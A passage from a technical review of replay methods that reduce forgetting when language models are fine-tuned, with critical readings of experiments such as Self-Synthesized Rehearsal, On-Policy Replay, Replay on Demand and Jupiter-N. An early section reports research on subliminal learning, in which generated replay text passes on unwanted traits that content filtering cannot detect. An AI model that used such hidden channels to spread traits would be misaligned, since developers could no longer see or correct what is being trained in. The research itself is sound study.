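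The comparison with replay is limited because Tang and colleagues mostly studied animal preferences in a 160-million-parameter model, and their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training that also damaged the student's language modelling. Researchers have disagreed about whether LoRA causes the effect, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent.

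Because of subliminal learning, replay text may still transmit an unwanted trait after every explicit mention of it has been removed. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. A model's own replay text can preserve such a trait if the reference model already has it, while text from another model can introduce a new one.

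## Many tasks in sequence: filtered replay and copied errors

Most of the experiments described so far fine-tuned a model once. Developers often update the same model many times, so the reference model for the tenth update has already been changed by nine earlier ones. Its samples reflect what it has learned, forgotten or got wrong, and errors could build up from one update to the next. This has done little visible damage in sequences of eight to ten tasks, but in sequences of 100 tasks replay has slowed forgetting without stopping it.

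### Old examples as prompts for new ones

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, divided the work of writing replay text between two versions of a model. After each task, their method has three steps:

1. The original base model sees two real examples of the task and writes a new question and answer in the same form.
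2. The latest model, which has just learned the task, replaces the answer with its own.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the new examples into 20 groups by similarity, and the developer keeps those nearest the centre of each group.

The base model writes the questions because fine-tuning on specific tasks weakens a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The latest model answers them because the base model never learned the task.

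Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b with LoRA on the same five kinds of task used in the SA-SFT experiments, using 2,000 examples of each, and averaged the results over three task orders. They also ran one sequence of ten tasks. The scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

| Replay | Five tasks: score | Five tasks: backward transfer | Ten tasks: score | Ten tasks: backward transfer |
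|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | −42.4 | 17.3 | −53.6 |
| 1% of the real data | 49.7 | −4.0 | 60.6 | −5.7 |
| 10% of the real data | 50.3 | −3.0 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| Generated examples | 52.2 | −0.8 | 63.2 | −1.6 |
| All tasks trained together | 53.1 | – | 64.7 | – |

Replaying generated examples scored about two points higher than replaying real ones and came close to training on all the tasks at once. The two sets of examples differed in their questions, answers and selection method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference produced the advantage. The method still needs some real data, since it uses 1% of each task's training set (20 examples) as prompts. People could write these examples by hand if the original data were missing.

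Twenty real examples per task prevented most of the forgetting, and increasing the number to 200 raised the score by less than a point. The model evidently needed only a reminder of each task, much as ten refusals were enough to restore a damaged model's safety in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

SERS, a successor from Wang and colleagues, creates new questions by masking parts of existing text and filling in templates. It blends the base model's answers with the fine-tuned model's to keep the replay text from becoming too specialised. It also relaxes or tightens a penalty on change based on how similar the tasks are. In their tests, it reduced forgetting by more than 2 points compared with strong earlier generated-replay methods.

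### Fresh answers before every task

Self-Synthesized Rehearsal generates one set of examples for each task and keeps it, whereas *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates new answers before every new task. The latter keeps all the old training prompts and has the latest model answer each one once. A scoring rule ranks the answers, and the highest-scoring ones, in equal numbers from each earlier task, join the new task's data for ordinary training with hard targets.

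The main version scores each answer with the task's own test metric, which requires the original reference answers. It can therefore make better use of stored data but can't replace missing data. A second version, OPR-SC, needs only the prompts and ranks answers by the average log-probability the model gave their tokens.

Both versions sample at a temperature of 0.1. In the three-token example, this would give A a probability of almost 1, so the replay text preserves the model's most likely answer but not its uncertainty. This suits multiple-choice questions better than open-ended writing.

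Chen and colleagues tested the method on TRACE, a benchmark with eight tasks in a fixed order. The tasks are judging the stance of Chinese social media posts, classifying statements about US monetary policy, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions, solving two sets of short mathematics problems, and simplifying German news. Each has 5,000 training examples. With the main budget of 1%, the replay set holds 50 answers in total, or about seven per earlier task by the last task. The baseline replays 1% of the real data from each earlier task, which would be 350 examples by the last task if the paper's description is exact.

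The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues also published the score on every task at every stage. These scores don't always agree with the summary figures, so the table includes both the reported figures and those calculated from the task scores.

| Method | Accuracy: reported | Accuracy: from task scores | Backward transfer: reported | Backward transfer: from task scores |
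|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 55.0 | 57.7 | −13.9 | −11.3 |
| Real answers (1%) | 62.6 | 65.5 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| Own answers, chosen by test metric | 65.5 | 66.1 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Own answers, chosen by confidence | 65.1 | 65.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| SDFT | 61.2 | 61.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Replaying the model's own best answers instead of real answers cut forgetting almost in half and raised accuracy by 2.9 points, according to the reported figures. The improvements are smaller when calculated from the task scores, with forgetting reduced by a fifth and accuracy raised by 0.6 points.

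Chen and colleagues report similar gains for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For Llama, they report averages of 61.9 with the model's own answers and 58.3 with real ones, but the individual task scores average 59.3 and 58.3, which is a smaller gap. With answers chosen by confidence, Qwen3-8B's final score is exactly 2.58 points above that of Qwen2.5-7B on all eight tasks. With real answers, the difference is exactly 0.40 points on six of the eight. Separate training runs on two different models would almost never produce such a pattern, so the Qwen3-8B figures can't count as a replication. The remaining results are evidence that the model's own answers have a small advantage over real ones at a very small budget.

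The accuracy advantage disappears at larger replay budgets. When Chen and colleagues replayed 10% instead of 1%, Qwen2.5-7B reached 66.1 with real answers and 65.9 with its own. Replaying its own answers still led to slightly less forgetting, with a backward transfer of −0.7 compared with −1.4.

Backward transfer can also depend heavily on which task comes last. Without replay, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74% on the monetary policy statements just after learning them. The score fell to 34% after the Python task and to zero after the science questions, then rose to 66% after the first set of mathematics problems and ended at 28% after the German news. The mathematics problems could not have taught the model about monetary policy, so it must have kept most of that knowledge throughout. The science answers consist of a letter followed by an explanation, and the model may have begun adding explanations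 that the exact-match scoring rejected. The monetary policy task accounts for more than half of the forgetting in the run without replay. If the cause was a change in answer format, that would help explain how seven replayed answers per task could help so much, since a few examples are enough to show the expected format.

### What the filter contributes

Chen and colleagues tested whether answer quality matters by replacing the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones from the same pool, using a 10% budget.

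| Replayed answers (10%) | Accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 66.1 | −1.4 |
| Model's own, highest-scoring | 65.9 | −0.7 |
| Model's own, lowest-scoring | 65.0 | −3.5 |

In their abstract, they present this result as evidence that the method works because the answers come from the model's own distribution. But in their discussion of the experiment, they call the filter "the decisive factor" and say that sampling from the model is not enough by itself. The result fits the second explanation better, because the same model wrote both sets of answers and only the scores differed.

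However, neither the highest-scoring nor the lowest-scoring answers are a representative sample of the model's answers. By the last task, the budget allows about 71 answers for each earlier task. If the model answers 90% of a task's 5,000 prompts correctly, the 71 highest-scoring answers could all be right and the 71 lowest-scoring all wrong, whereas a random 71 would include about seven errors. Chen and colleagues did not test a random selection, so their experiment doesn't show whether filtering improves on ordinary self-generated replay. InstructReplay worked well without removing any incorrect answers.

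Replaying even the lowest-scoring answers prevented most of the forgetting seen without replay. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is still a single letter, so training on it can keep the model answering in the right format while teaching it the wrong content.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the filter. They show that a small training step on the replayed answers changes the model only slightly if those answers already had high probability under the model. They acknowledge that their bound does not cover steps on the new task, which cause most forgetting. The argument also assumes that answers with high test scores tend to be the probable ones, which fails when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

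### Confident errors and a task that was never learned

Choosing answers by confidence lets fluent but wrong answers into the replay set. Chen and colleagues blame such mistakes for a low score on the first set of mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-7B finished at 59.6 when it replayed its most confident answers and at 67.7 when it replayed answers selected using the test metric.

Most of this gap seems to have a different cause, because it appeared before the model had replayed any of its own answers to these problems. Just after learning the task, the model scored 57.1 in the confidence version and 69.3 in the other. Scores at that point ranged from 57.1 to 75.2 across the five methods, so the task seems to give unstable results. Copying confident errors is a real risk of filtering by confidence, but this experiment is weak evidence of it.

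SDFT, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, had the least forgetting on the benchmark, but its accuracy was low, mainly because the model learned one task poorly. It scored 26.6 on meeting summaries immediately after training on them, compared with 68 to 69 for the other methods, and 27.8 at the end. Backward transfer on this task was slightly positive because the model had never learned to write the summaries well. On the other seven tasks, SDFT averaged 66.0, close to the 66.4 for replay with either real answers or the model's own best answers.

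Chen and colleagues suggest that the model copied invented details from its own summaries because nothing in the training rewarded accuracy. They also found that the model's training loss on summaries, code and German news stayed about ten times as high as with their own method. These tasks require the largest changes in behaviour, and a penalty for departing from a teacher model makes such changes harder. They describe SDFT as ordinary fine-tuning with an added KL penalty, but the original method works differently, so the failure may be specific to their version.

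### How errors could build up

Suppose that each update corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of a model's old answers in spite of replay. If the updated model then writes the next replay corpus, the corrupted answers become training targets, and nothing in later rounds corrects them. After $n$ updates, the share of old answers that are still intact is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 82% after 10 updates but 13% after 100, so an error rate that is small for one update can corrupt most of the old answers over a long sequence.

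A stored corpus avoids much of this. If the developer keeps the examples that the model writes just after learning a task, every later update trains the model towards those same answers. Self-Synthesized Rehearsal works this way. However, the corpus grows with each task and permanently preserves any mistakes in the original examples.

Errors from biased sampling compound faster than random errors. In the three-token example, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.81. If the model learned that distribution exactly and generated the next corpus at the same temperature, the probability would rise to 0.91, and to 0.97 after a third round. Replay would change the model less than this because training starts from its existing weights, but each round would still raise the probability of A.

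Rare text can disappear even when sampling is unbiased. Suppose a model learns only from its latest corpus and copies the frequencies there exactly. A phrase expected to appear once in the first corpus has a 37% chance of being absent from it, and once absent, it never returns. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% by the second corpus, 73% by the fifth and 84% by the tenth. A real model would lose less, because the knowledge in its weights does not vanish as soon as a corpus omits it.

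On TRACE, copied errors did not clearly build up over eight tasks. The most useful evidence comes from the first task, on Chinese social media posts, when the model chose its answers by confidence, because no reference answers corrected its mistakes. The score on that task fell from 56.4 to 51.7 during the second task and then stayed between 50.0 and 51.9 through six more rounds. If errors had compounded, the score would have kept falling. But this is a mild test, because the task has only three possible answers and only seven updates followed it.

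### What research on model collapse implies

The most familiar warning about training on generated text comes from Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 work on model collapse. According to Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, they retrained language models on the models' own output and saw repeated phrases within ten generations. Theoretical studies attribute the damage to small errors that accumulate across generations. Several also found that these errors stay bounded if the real data remains in the training set.

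In a collapse experiment, the next model learns the whole distribution from generated text, whereas a model trained with self-generated replay already has the behaviour in its weights and needs the text only to retain that behaviour while it learns something else. Collapse is therefore no reason to expect harm from one round of replay.

The reassuring results about real data do not fully apply to replay either. They assume real data from the distribution the model is supposed to preserve, but in replay the fresh data covers the new task. For example, ten thousand accurate medical articles will not correct a replayed error about French history. Keeping even a small sample of real examples from earlier tasks would bring replay closer to the conditions behind those results.

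*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) analyses a more abstract version of the problem. A learner sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. In the replay version, an opponent may also feed the learner its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones. If a fixed number of examples is enough for any of the candidate languages, the same number is enough with replay, provided the learner restricts its early outputs. Under weaker requirements for success, replay can make a solvable problem impossible. This is partly because a learner that sees one of its earlier outputs again cannot tell whether it is a genuine example or a replayed one. By contrast, a developer who adds replay text on purpose knows which text the model wrote and can label or discard it.

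Liu and Han found that some rapid collapse is caused by reusing the same random seed when sampling text. They fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own continuations, used the resulting model to write the next set, and repeated this for three generations. When every generation used the random seed 42, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed the seed in each generation, the share ended at 0.95, and with a separate seed for every text it stayed above 0.99.

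The program they used, vLLM, draws a random number $q_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary and selects the token with the largest $p_v/q_v$. If a whole batch shares one seed, every text gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with probability $p$ and random number $x$ then wins with probability

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x(1-p)}{p}\right).$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $x = 0.01$, this is 0.91. A token that should appear at that position in a tenth of the texts appears there in about nine tenths of them. Fine-tuning makes the token even more likely, and reusing the seed favours it again in the next generation.

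Anyone who generates replay text in several rounds should therefore give each request its own seed. The risk of repetition is greatest with BOS sampling, where all the prompts are identical and a shared seed would make the model write the same text repeatedly within a single batch.

Self-training remained unsafe even with separate seeds. Five of Liu and Han's eight models drifted slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations, even though their texts remained varied. The models trained only on their own filtered output, so the result shows the risk of pure self-training more than the risk of replay.

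### One hundred tasks

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* reports the longest test of generated replay. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, without keeping any of the old sets. One dataset paired random six-character codes with random four-character codes. Another contained invented facts, and a third contained real questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts. The tests repeated the training questions.

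Before each new set, the latest model generated 300 replay samples, which the researchers used with soft targets and then discarded. They combined replay with up to three other methods. The most important was merging each task's LoRA update into the model's weights and starting a new LoRA for the next task, instead of training the same LoRA matrices throughout. The other two were a penalty on changes to important weights and a KL penalty on the new task's data.

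| Method | Random codes: recalled (%) | Invented facts: recalled (%) | Real facts: recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA training | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Merging | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Replay and merging | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| Replay, merging and both penalties | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 |

The model recalled nearly every answer just after learning it, so the low figures reflect forgetting. The gain from combining replay and merging was far larger than the sum of their separate gains. With ordinary training, accuracy on a set fell by half after one or two further tasks. The same drop took 4 to 11 tasks with replay alone and 19 to 44 with the best combinations. In every case, accuracy kept falling as more tasks followed.

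The small size of the replay corpus helps explain the decline. By the last task, the model had learned 9,900 earlier pairs in each of the first two datasets. Even if all 300 samples contained different, correct pairs, they would cover only 3% of those earlier pairs. A random code with one wrong character is useless for retaining the original pair, and soft targets cannot correct the error because they come from the same model that generated the code.

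Sampling temperature affected the variation between runs more than the average recall. In one combination, average recall was 21.2% at a temperature of 0.7 and 20.8% at 1.5, but the standard deviation across three runs was 7.9 points at 0.7 and 2.1 at 1.5. Samples generated at the lower temperature were less varied and covered fewer of the old answers, so recall depended more on chance.

Replay did not protect the model's general abilities. The original model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and knowledge. With merging, the best combinations averaged about 13% after training on the invented or real facts and less than 8% after the random codes. After the random codes, the model also scored near chance on a multiple-choice knowledge test that didn't require it to write anything, so a change of format can't explain the whole loss. Each replay sample began with a special token that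 had appeared only before the new questions and answers, so the replayed text resembled the earlier tasks and contained little, if any, text like the model's pretraining data.

### Choosing what to replay from a task bank

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) address this gap in coverage with a "task bank", a list of abilities the model should preserve. The frozen reference model writes questions and answers for each entry. Their bank described four existing tests, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and BoolQ. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on medical exam questions and measured the average change on four other tests of science, common sense and arithmetic that were not used to generate the replay text.

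| Replay | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.0 | −4.4 | −3.5 |
| Real examples from the bank's tests | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Generated examples | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Generated examples did better than real ones at every size, although nobody checked the answers, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that replay can reproduce a model's errors. Replay worked better when it covered more entries. When the 4-billion-parameter model learned to classify Chinese posts, its scores on the other tests fell by an average of 4.3 points without replay and 4.0 points with one entry replayed, but rose by 1.1 points with all four replayed.

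Average scores can hide forgetting because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. In two runs without replay, an average of 3.56% of answers on the four other tests changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. Cho and colleagues therefore also measured retention, the share of initially correct answers that remain correct. Retention in the 4-billion-parameter model was 96.0% with all four entries. With only two allowed, it was 95.7% if the model chose them after reading about the new task and 92.9% if they were picked at random. The smaller models did no better choosing entries themselves than with random ones.

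These runs added replay on top of the new data. When the total was fixed at 256 examples and 59 of them were replay, the largest loss on any of the other tests shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7. But the gain on the medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5, so part of the protection may have come from the model learning less.

A model that updates itself repeatedly would also need to extend its bank. In a single run, the 1.7-billion-parameter model proposed new entries and replayed examples of them. It lost accuracy on the medical questions and on all four other tests, including a 59-point drop in arithmetic. Much of that drop came from answers in which the scoring program could not find a number. Cho and colleagues had no matching run with a fixed bank, so the new entries may not have caused the losses.

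They also updated the smallest model twice in a row, first on medical questions and then on Chinese posts. The table shows the model's largest loss on any single bank test, and on any single other test, after both updates.

| Replay | Largest loss: bank tests | Largest loss: other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Real examples | 2.4 | None (all improved) |
| Generated, original bank | 5.5 | 12.7 |
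| Generated, medical questions added to the bank | 9.8 | 3.7 |

Real examples worked best here, the reverse of the result for single updates. But each row comes from one run, and accuracy on the medical questions did not fall during the second update even without replay. So the experiment can't show whether generated replay preserves what a model learned in an earlier update.

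## Replay from real corpora: original data, substitutes and mixtures

When Cho and colleagues updated a model twice, replaying real examples limited forgetting better than replaying generated ones. Real text can also contain facts that a model would rarely write unprompted, and it doesn't repeat the model's own mistakes. If the original pretraining data is available, replaying a tiny amount of it prevents most forgetting, at least as measured by average loss. Substitute corpora also help, but less predictably.

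### How little original data is enough

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on a large web corpus. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and computer code, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new data. Fresh pretraining text, with hard targets, made up 0 to 5% of each training mixture. They compared the models at the point of lowest loss on held-out new text.

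A mixture with 1% pretraining text prevented most of the forgetting and barely affected learning. In one run, this took only about 600,000 tokens of replay. The following formula predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

$$L_{\text{old}} = L^{0}_{\text{old}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $L^{0}_{\text{old}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of new tokens available, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of new text. In this formula, replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times as large and cuts the middle term to a quarter. The same share of replay cuts the term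 to about a twenty-eighth for generated mathematics problems, which differ greatly from web pages, but only halves it for Wikipedia, which is much closer to the pretraining data.

The constant $E$, about 0.05, remains no matter how much data is replayed. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than the one used at the end of pretraining, which undid some of the benefit of lowering the rate during pretraining.

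A model can have a low average loss and still have forgotten some facts. Even the smallest model was pretrained on 5 billion tokens, so 600,000 tokens is about 0.01% of the original text and can't include most of the rare facts in it. Bethune and colleagues also limited the amount of distinct replay text. A small amount was enough for short runs, but in longer runs the text repeated many times and the smallest model began to overfit to it.

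Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, recommend somewhat more replay. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on simple reasoning puzzles mixed with educational web text and found no meaningful benefit from a replay share above 5 to 10%. The lowest share they tested was 5%, so the result doesn't conflict with the 1% figure.

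The web text preserved the model's GSM8K score only after a small amount of mathematics was added to it. In the SA-SFT experiments, however, removing mathematics from the self-generated dialogues did not change the GSM8K score. This could be because the dialogues, unlike web pages, showed the model answering questions in its usual way, or because there were as many dialogues as new examples.

It is not known whether 1% of generated text would work as well as 1% of original data. Bansal and Sanghavi came closest to testing this. They replayed a tenth as much generated text as new data, and OLMo-1B kept most of its average score.

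### Replay that improves the new task

A little replay sometimes also lowered the loss on held-out text from the new domain, as it did when Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models on 900,000 tokens of emails. Too much replay raised the loss on held-out emails.

Kotha and Liang (2026) studied this effect directly in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on C4, a corpus of web pages, and then trained them for many passes over 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. When they added C4 text to the second stage, they shortened the first stage to keep the total number of steps the same. They also tuned the learning rate and number of passes for the model without replay, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the gains.

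They measured data efficiency, meaning how many times as much new data the model would need to reach the same loss without replay. In one set of runs, each stage had its own learning rate schedule, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In the other, a single schedule covered both stages, a setup developers call mid-training.

| New data | Data efficiency: fine-tuning | Data efficiency: mid-training |
|---|---|---|
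| Instructions (Flan) | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| Code (StarCoder) | 1.09 | 1.53 |

Changing the schedule mattered more than adding replay. Without any replay, mid-training was between 2.8 and 9.9 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning. But a developer who downloads a finished model can't change its pretraining schedule, though they can still add replay.

Replay helped most when pretraining had not included the new material. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code into the first stage, replay in the second stage no longer helped. They tested replay shares from 25% to 87.5%, far above the 1% that was enough to prevent most forgetting in Bethune and colleagues' runs.

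They also fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on two kinds of data that were probably rare in pretraining. Since Meta has not released the model's training data, they replayed substitutes. Replaying public instruction data improved web navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%, and helped more than replaying demonstrations from another web navigation dataset. Replaying web text while the model learned from 200 million tokens of Basque improved accuracy on Basque common-sense questions by up to 2%. Replay added training steps in these runs, so the comparison is less strict than the one with small models.

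Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. The first is that replay may soften the sharp rise in loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning, or give the model more time to recover from it. They say they don't yet know whether this spike does lasting harm.

The second explanation is overfitting, illustrated with a linear model in 400 dimensions. The model first learns one set of coefficients from plentiful data, then a slightly different set from a few noisy examples. With fewer than 400 new examples, it can fit all of them exactly, including the noise. Adding old examples prevents this because a change that fits only the noise would make the old predictions worse. But in the linear model, penalizing large coefficients worked much better than replay. For a language model, the closest equivalent is weight decay, which worked less well than replay, so the linear model can't fully explain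 the gains.

If replay helps by limiting overfitting, replaying a model's own text should help too, since it also penalises unnecessary changes. Kotha and Liang did not test this, and other experiments gave mixed results. Replaying BOS samples improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B's medical score, and SA-SFT usually gave the best scores on the new tasks. But generated replay made almost no difference to how much mathematics OLMo-1B learned or how many new facts the models in the InstructReplay experiments learned. None of these experiments measured data efficiency, so they don't show that a model's own text can replace pretraining data for improving it.

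### Choosing replay text by its loss

A fixed replay share treats all old text alike, although some of it is at much greater risk of being forgotten. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, instead choose the text during training. They give each old text $x$ the score

$$\ell_{\theta}(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

which is the amount by which its loss has risen since the start. They score each new text by how far its loss exceeds that of a specialist model that has already trained on the new data. At every step, the program scores twice as many texts as it needs, half old and half new, and trains on those with the highest scores. Replay is almost absent at first, because the old texts all score zero, and increases as the model forgets.

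Thede and colleagues trained Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 on German and replayed data from its own pretraining corpus. For Qwen3.5, whose developers have not released its pretraining data, they used the Nemotron corpus as a substitute. In the table, the rise in loss is on held-out text from the replay corpus, and the drop in test scores is an average over knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability.

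| Model and replay | Replay share (%) | Loss on German | Rise in loss on old text | Drop in test scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B: none | 0 | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron 12B: fixed | 17 | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron 12B: fixed | 32 | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B: chosen by loss | 24 | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B: none | 0 | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B: fixed | 17 | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
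| Qwen3.5 9B: chosen by loss | 16 | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B: none | 0 | 1.849 | 0.521 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B: fixed | 17 | 1.863 | 0.036 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B: chosen by loss | 18 | 1.859 | 0.028 | 10.7 |

When a program chose which of Nemotron's own pretraining data to replay, the model retained about as much as it did with a fixed replay share of 32%, and it learned German better while using less replay. The program concentrated on the sources most at risk of being forgotten, using some of them at about twice their normal rate.

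The substitute corpus also helped Qwen, where a fixed share of 17% halved the drop in test scores at both model sizes. It did so despite being external text with hard targets, which had made forgetting worse in Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment. Choosing the text by its loss kept loss on the corpus lower than fixed replay did, but test scores fell further, mainly in reasoning and mathematics. Each result comes from a single run, so the gaps of 0.9 and 1.7 points are uncertain, although both are in the same direction.

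Thede and colleagues suggest that the rise in loss measures forgetting less faithfully when the corpus doesn't match the model's own training data. For text sampled from the reference model, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence. But on a substitute corpus, a model can lower its loss by learning the corpus, which may hide forgetting of other abilities. They also note that Qwen's loss per token on the corpus was higher than Nemotron's before training, which suggests a poorer fit, but the comparison is only approximate because the two models tokenize text differently.

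The method cannot detect the loss of knowledge that the replay corpus doesn't contain. It also requires the developer to train the specialist model first and to score twice as many texts as the model trains on. A small model can be used to choose text for a larger one. Text chosen with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen worked about as well for a 35-billion-parameter version as a fixed share of 32% did. Samples from the reference model would make the score a more direct measure of forgetting, but Thede and colleagues did not test them.

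### Uneven protection from general data

*CapTrack*, which measures forgetting across 28 benchmarks, shows that general data protects some abilities better than others. In the main comparison, medium-sized models trained on either a legal mixture or an equal amount of Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. The models trained on Tulu 3 forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning than those trained on the legal mixture, followed instructions somewhat less well and refused fewer unsafe requests. But they handled reworded questions better, gave more complete answers and followed required output formats more reliably.

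Tulu 3 replaced the legal mixture instead of being added to it, so this comparison doesn't test replay. A second experiment came closer to testing replay by removing the general data from the legal mixture, and again some abilities improved while others got worse. For Llama, Qwen and Gemma, Tulu 3 is external text with its own style and patterns, so training on it can also cause forgetting.

In an experiment at the online retail company Shopify, a modest amount of general text preserved little when the new training was very large. Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, taught language models to find products by generating short codes that stand for them. In some runs, public web text, code and mathematics made up 10% of the tokens that counted towards the loss, replacing some of the shopping data. The 2.6-billion-parameter LFM2 trained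 on about 31 billion tokens and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 21 billion.

| Measure | LFM2 2.6B: no replay | LFM2 2.6B: replay | Qwen3 14B: no replay | Qwen3 14B: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 24.9 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 39.4 |
| Search relevance | 0.2876 | 0.2871 | 0.2962 | 0.2969 |
| Purchased products found by search | 0.3336 | 0.3276 | 0.3572 | 0.3553 |
| Purchased products recommended | 0.2096 | 0.2027 | 0.2207 | 0.2230 |

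Before this training, the models scored 64.6% and 80.4% on MMLU. Without replay, both fell to chance. Replay restored about a sixth of the loss in the smaller model and a quarter in the larger one. It also reduced the smaller model's recommendation score by about 3%, while the larger model's shopping scores barely changed. Limited capacity in the smaller model could explain this, but the two models differ in more than size, and the differences in shopping scores are small enough that repeated runs might change them.

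The contrast with Bethune and colleagues' 1% is large, but the experiments also differed greatly. Shopify's runs used hundreds of times as much new data as Bethune's largest run, and mainly trained the models to predict product codes, which are unlike anything in pretraining. The replay text was also a substitute for the original pretraining data. Kangaspunta and colleagues used replay only for their larger models and dropped it in the last phase of training, because they aimed to find products, not to preserve general knowledge.

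### Jupiter-N: real and generated replay together

The British company Locai Labs made Jupiter-N by adapting Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, to the Welsh language, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Its replay method, Forget-Me-Not, combines Nemotron's published data with new text generated by the unmodified model. The shares below are calculated from the dataset sizes in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*.

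| Part of the mixture | Examples | Share of examples (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron's new answers to UltraChat prompts | 8,200 | 7.1 | 13.3 |
| Nemotron's new reasoning traces | 2,060 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron's published instruction data | 15,000 | 12.9 | 52.0 |
| Data for the new abilities | 90,910 | 78.3 | 643.2 |

The technical report gives the share of on-policy data, defined as text generated by the unmodified Nemotron, as 22%, but the figures add up to that only if they include the published instruction data. Newly generated replay makes up about 9% of the examples and 2% of the tokens. Most of the other tokens come from records of terminal work. These records are about 20,000 tokens each, but training used 2,048-token sequences, so their share of the actual training may have been smaller.

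The line between replay and new data is also unclear. A Qwen model produced the 20,000 Welsh conversations by translating text from the same published Nemotron collection. Nemotron also wrote 2,000 answers about Jupiter-N's identity, but it was told to present itself as the new model, so these answers change the model's behaviour instead of preserving it.

Training used LoRA and hard targets for a single pass, with the loss covering only the assistant's turns. Jupiter-N kept the abilities that its developer tested:

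- On GSM8K it scored 94.0, compared with 93.6 for the original model.
- On IFEval it scored 90.2 with reasoning switched on, exactly as before, and 81.0 with reasoning off, up from 79.9.
- In a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, the harm score fell from 55.4% to 53.8% with reasoning on and from 78.6% to 73.4% with it off.

It also improved at the new tasks. Its score rose from 56.0 to 61.3 on a 400-question Welsh knowledge test, and from 43.6 to 52.7 on terminal work, a gain of five tasks out of 55.

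These results show that the whole recipe worked, but not that replay was responsible. There was no 120-billion-parameter run without replay, and a single pass of LoRA at a low learning rate might have caused little forgetting anyway. No run replayed only the original data or only the generated text, so the results can't show which source helped more.

The only evidence about generated replay alone comes from trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. With reasoning on, its IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without generated replay and to 88.2 with it. Its GSM8K score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without replay and to 81.1 with it, so replay did not preserve math performance. This comparison is weak because other settings also changed between the runs. The remaining loss on IFEval was one reason for adding the original data to the final mixture.

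### Comparing the sources in practice

| Consideration | Original data | Substitute corpus | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
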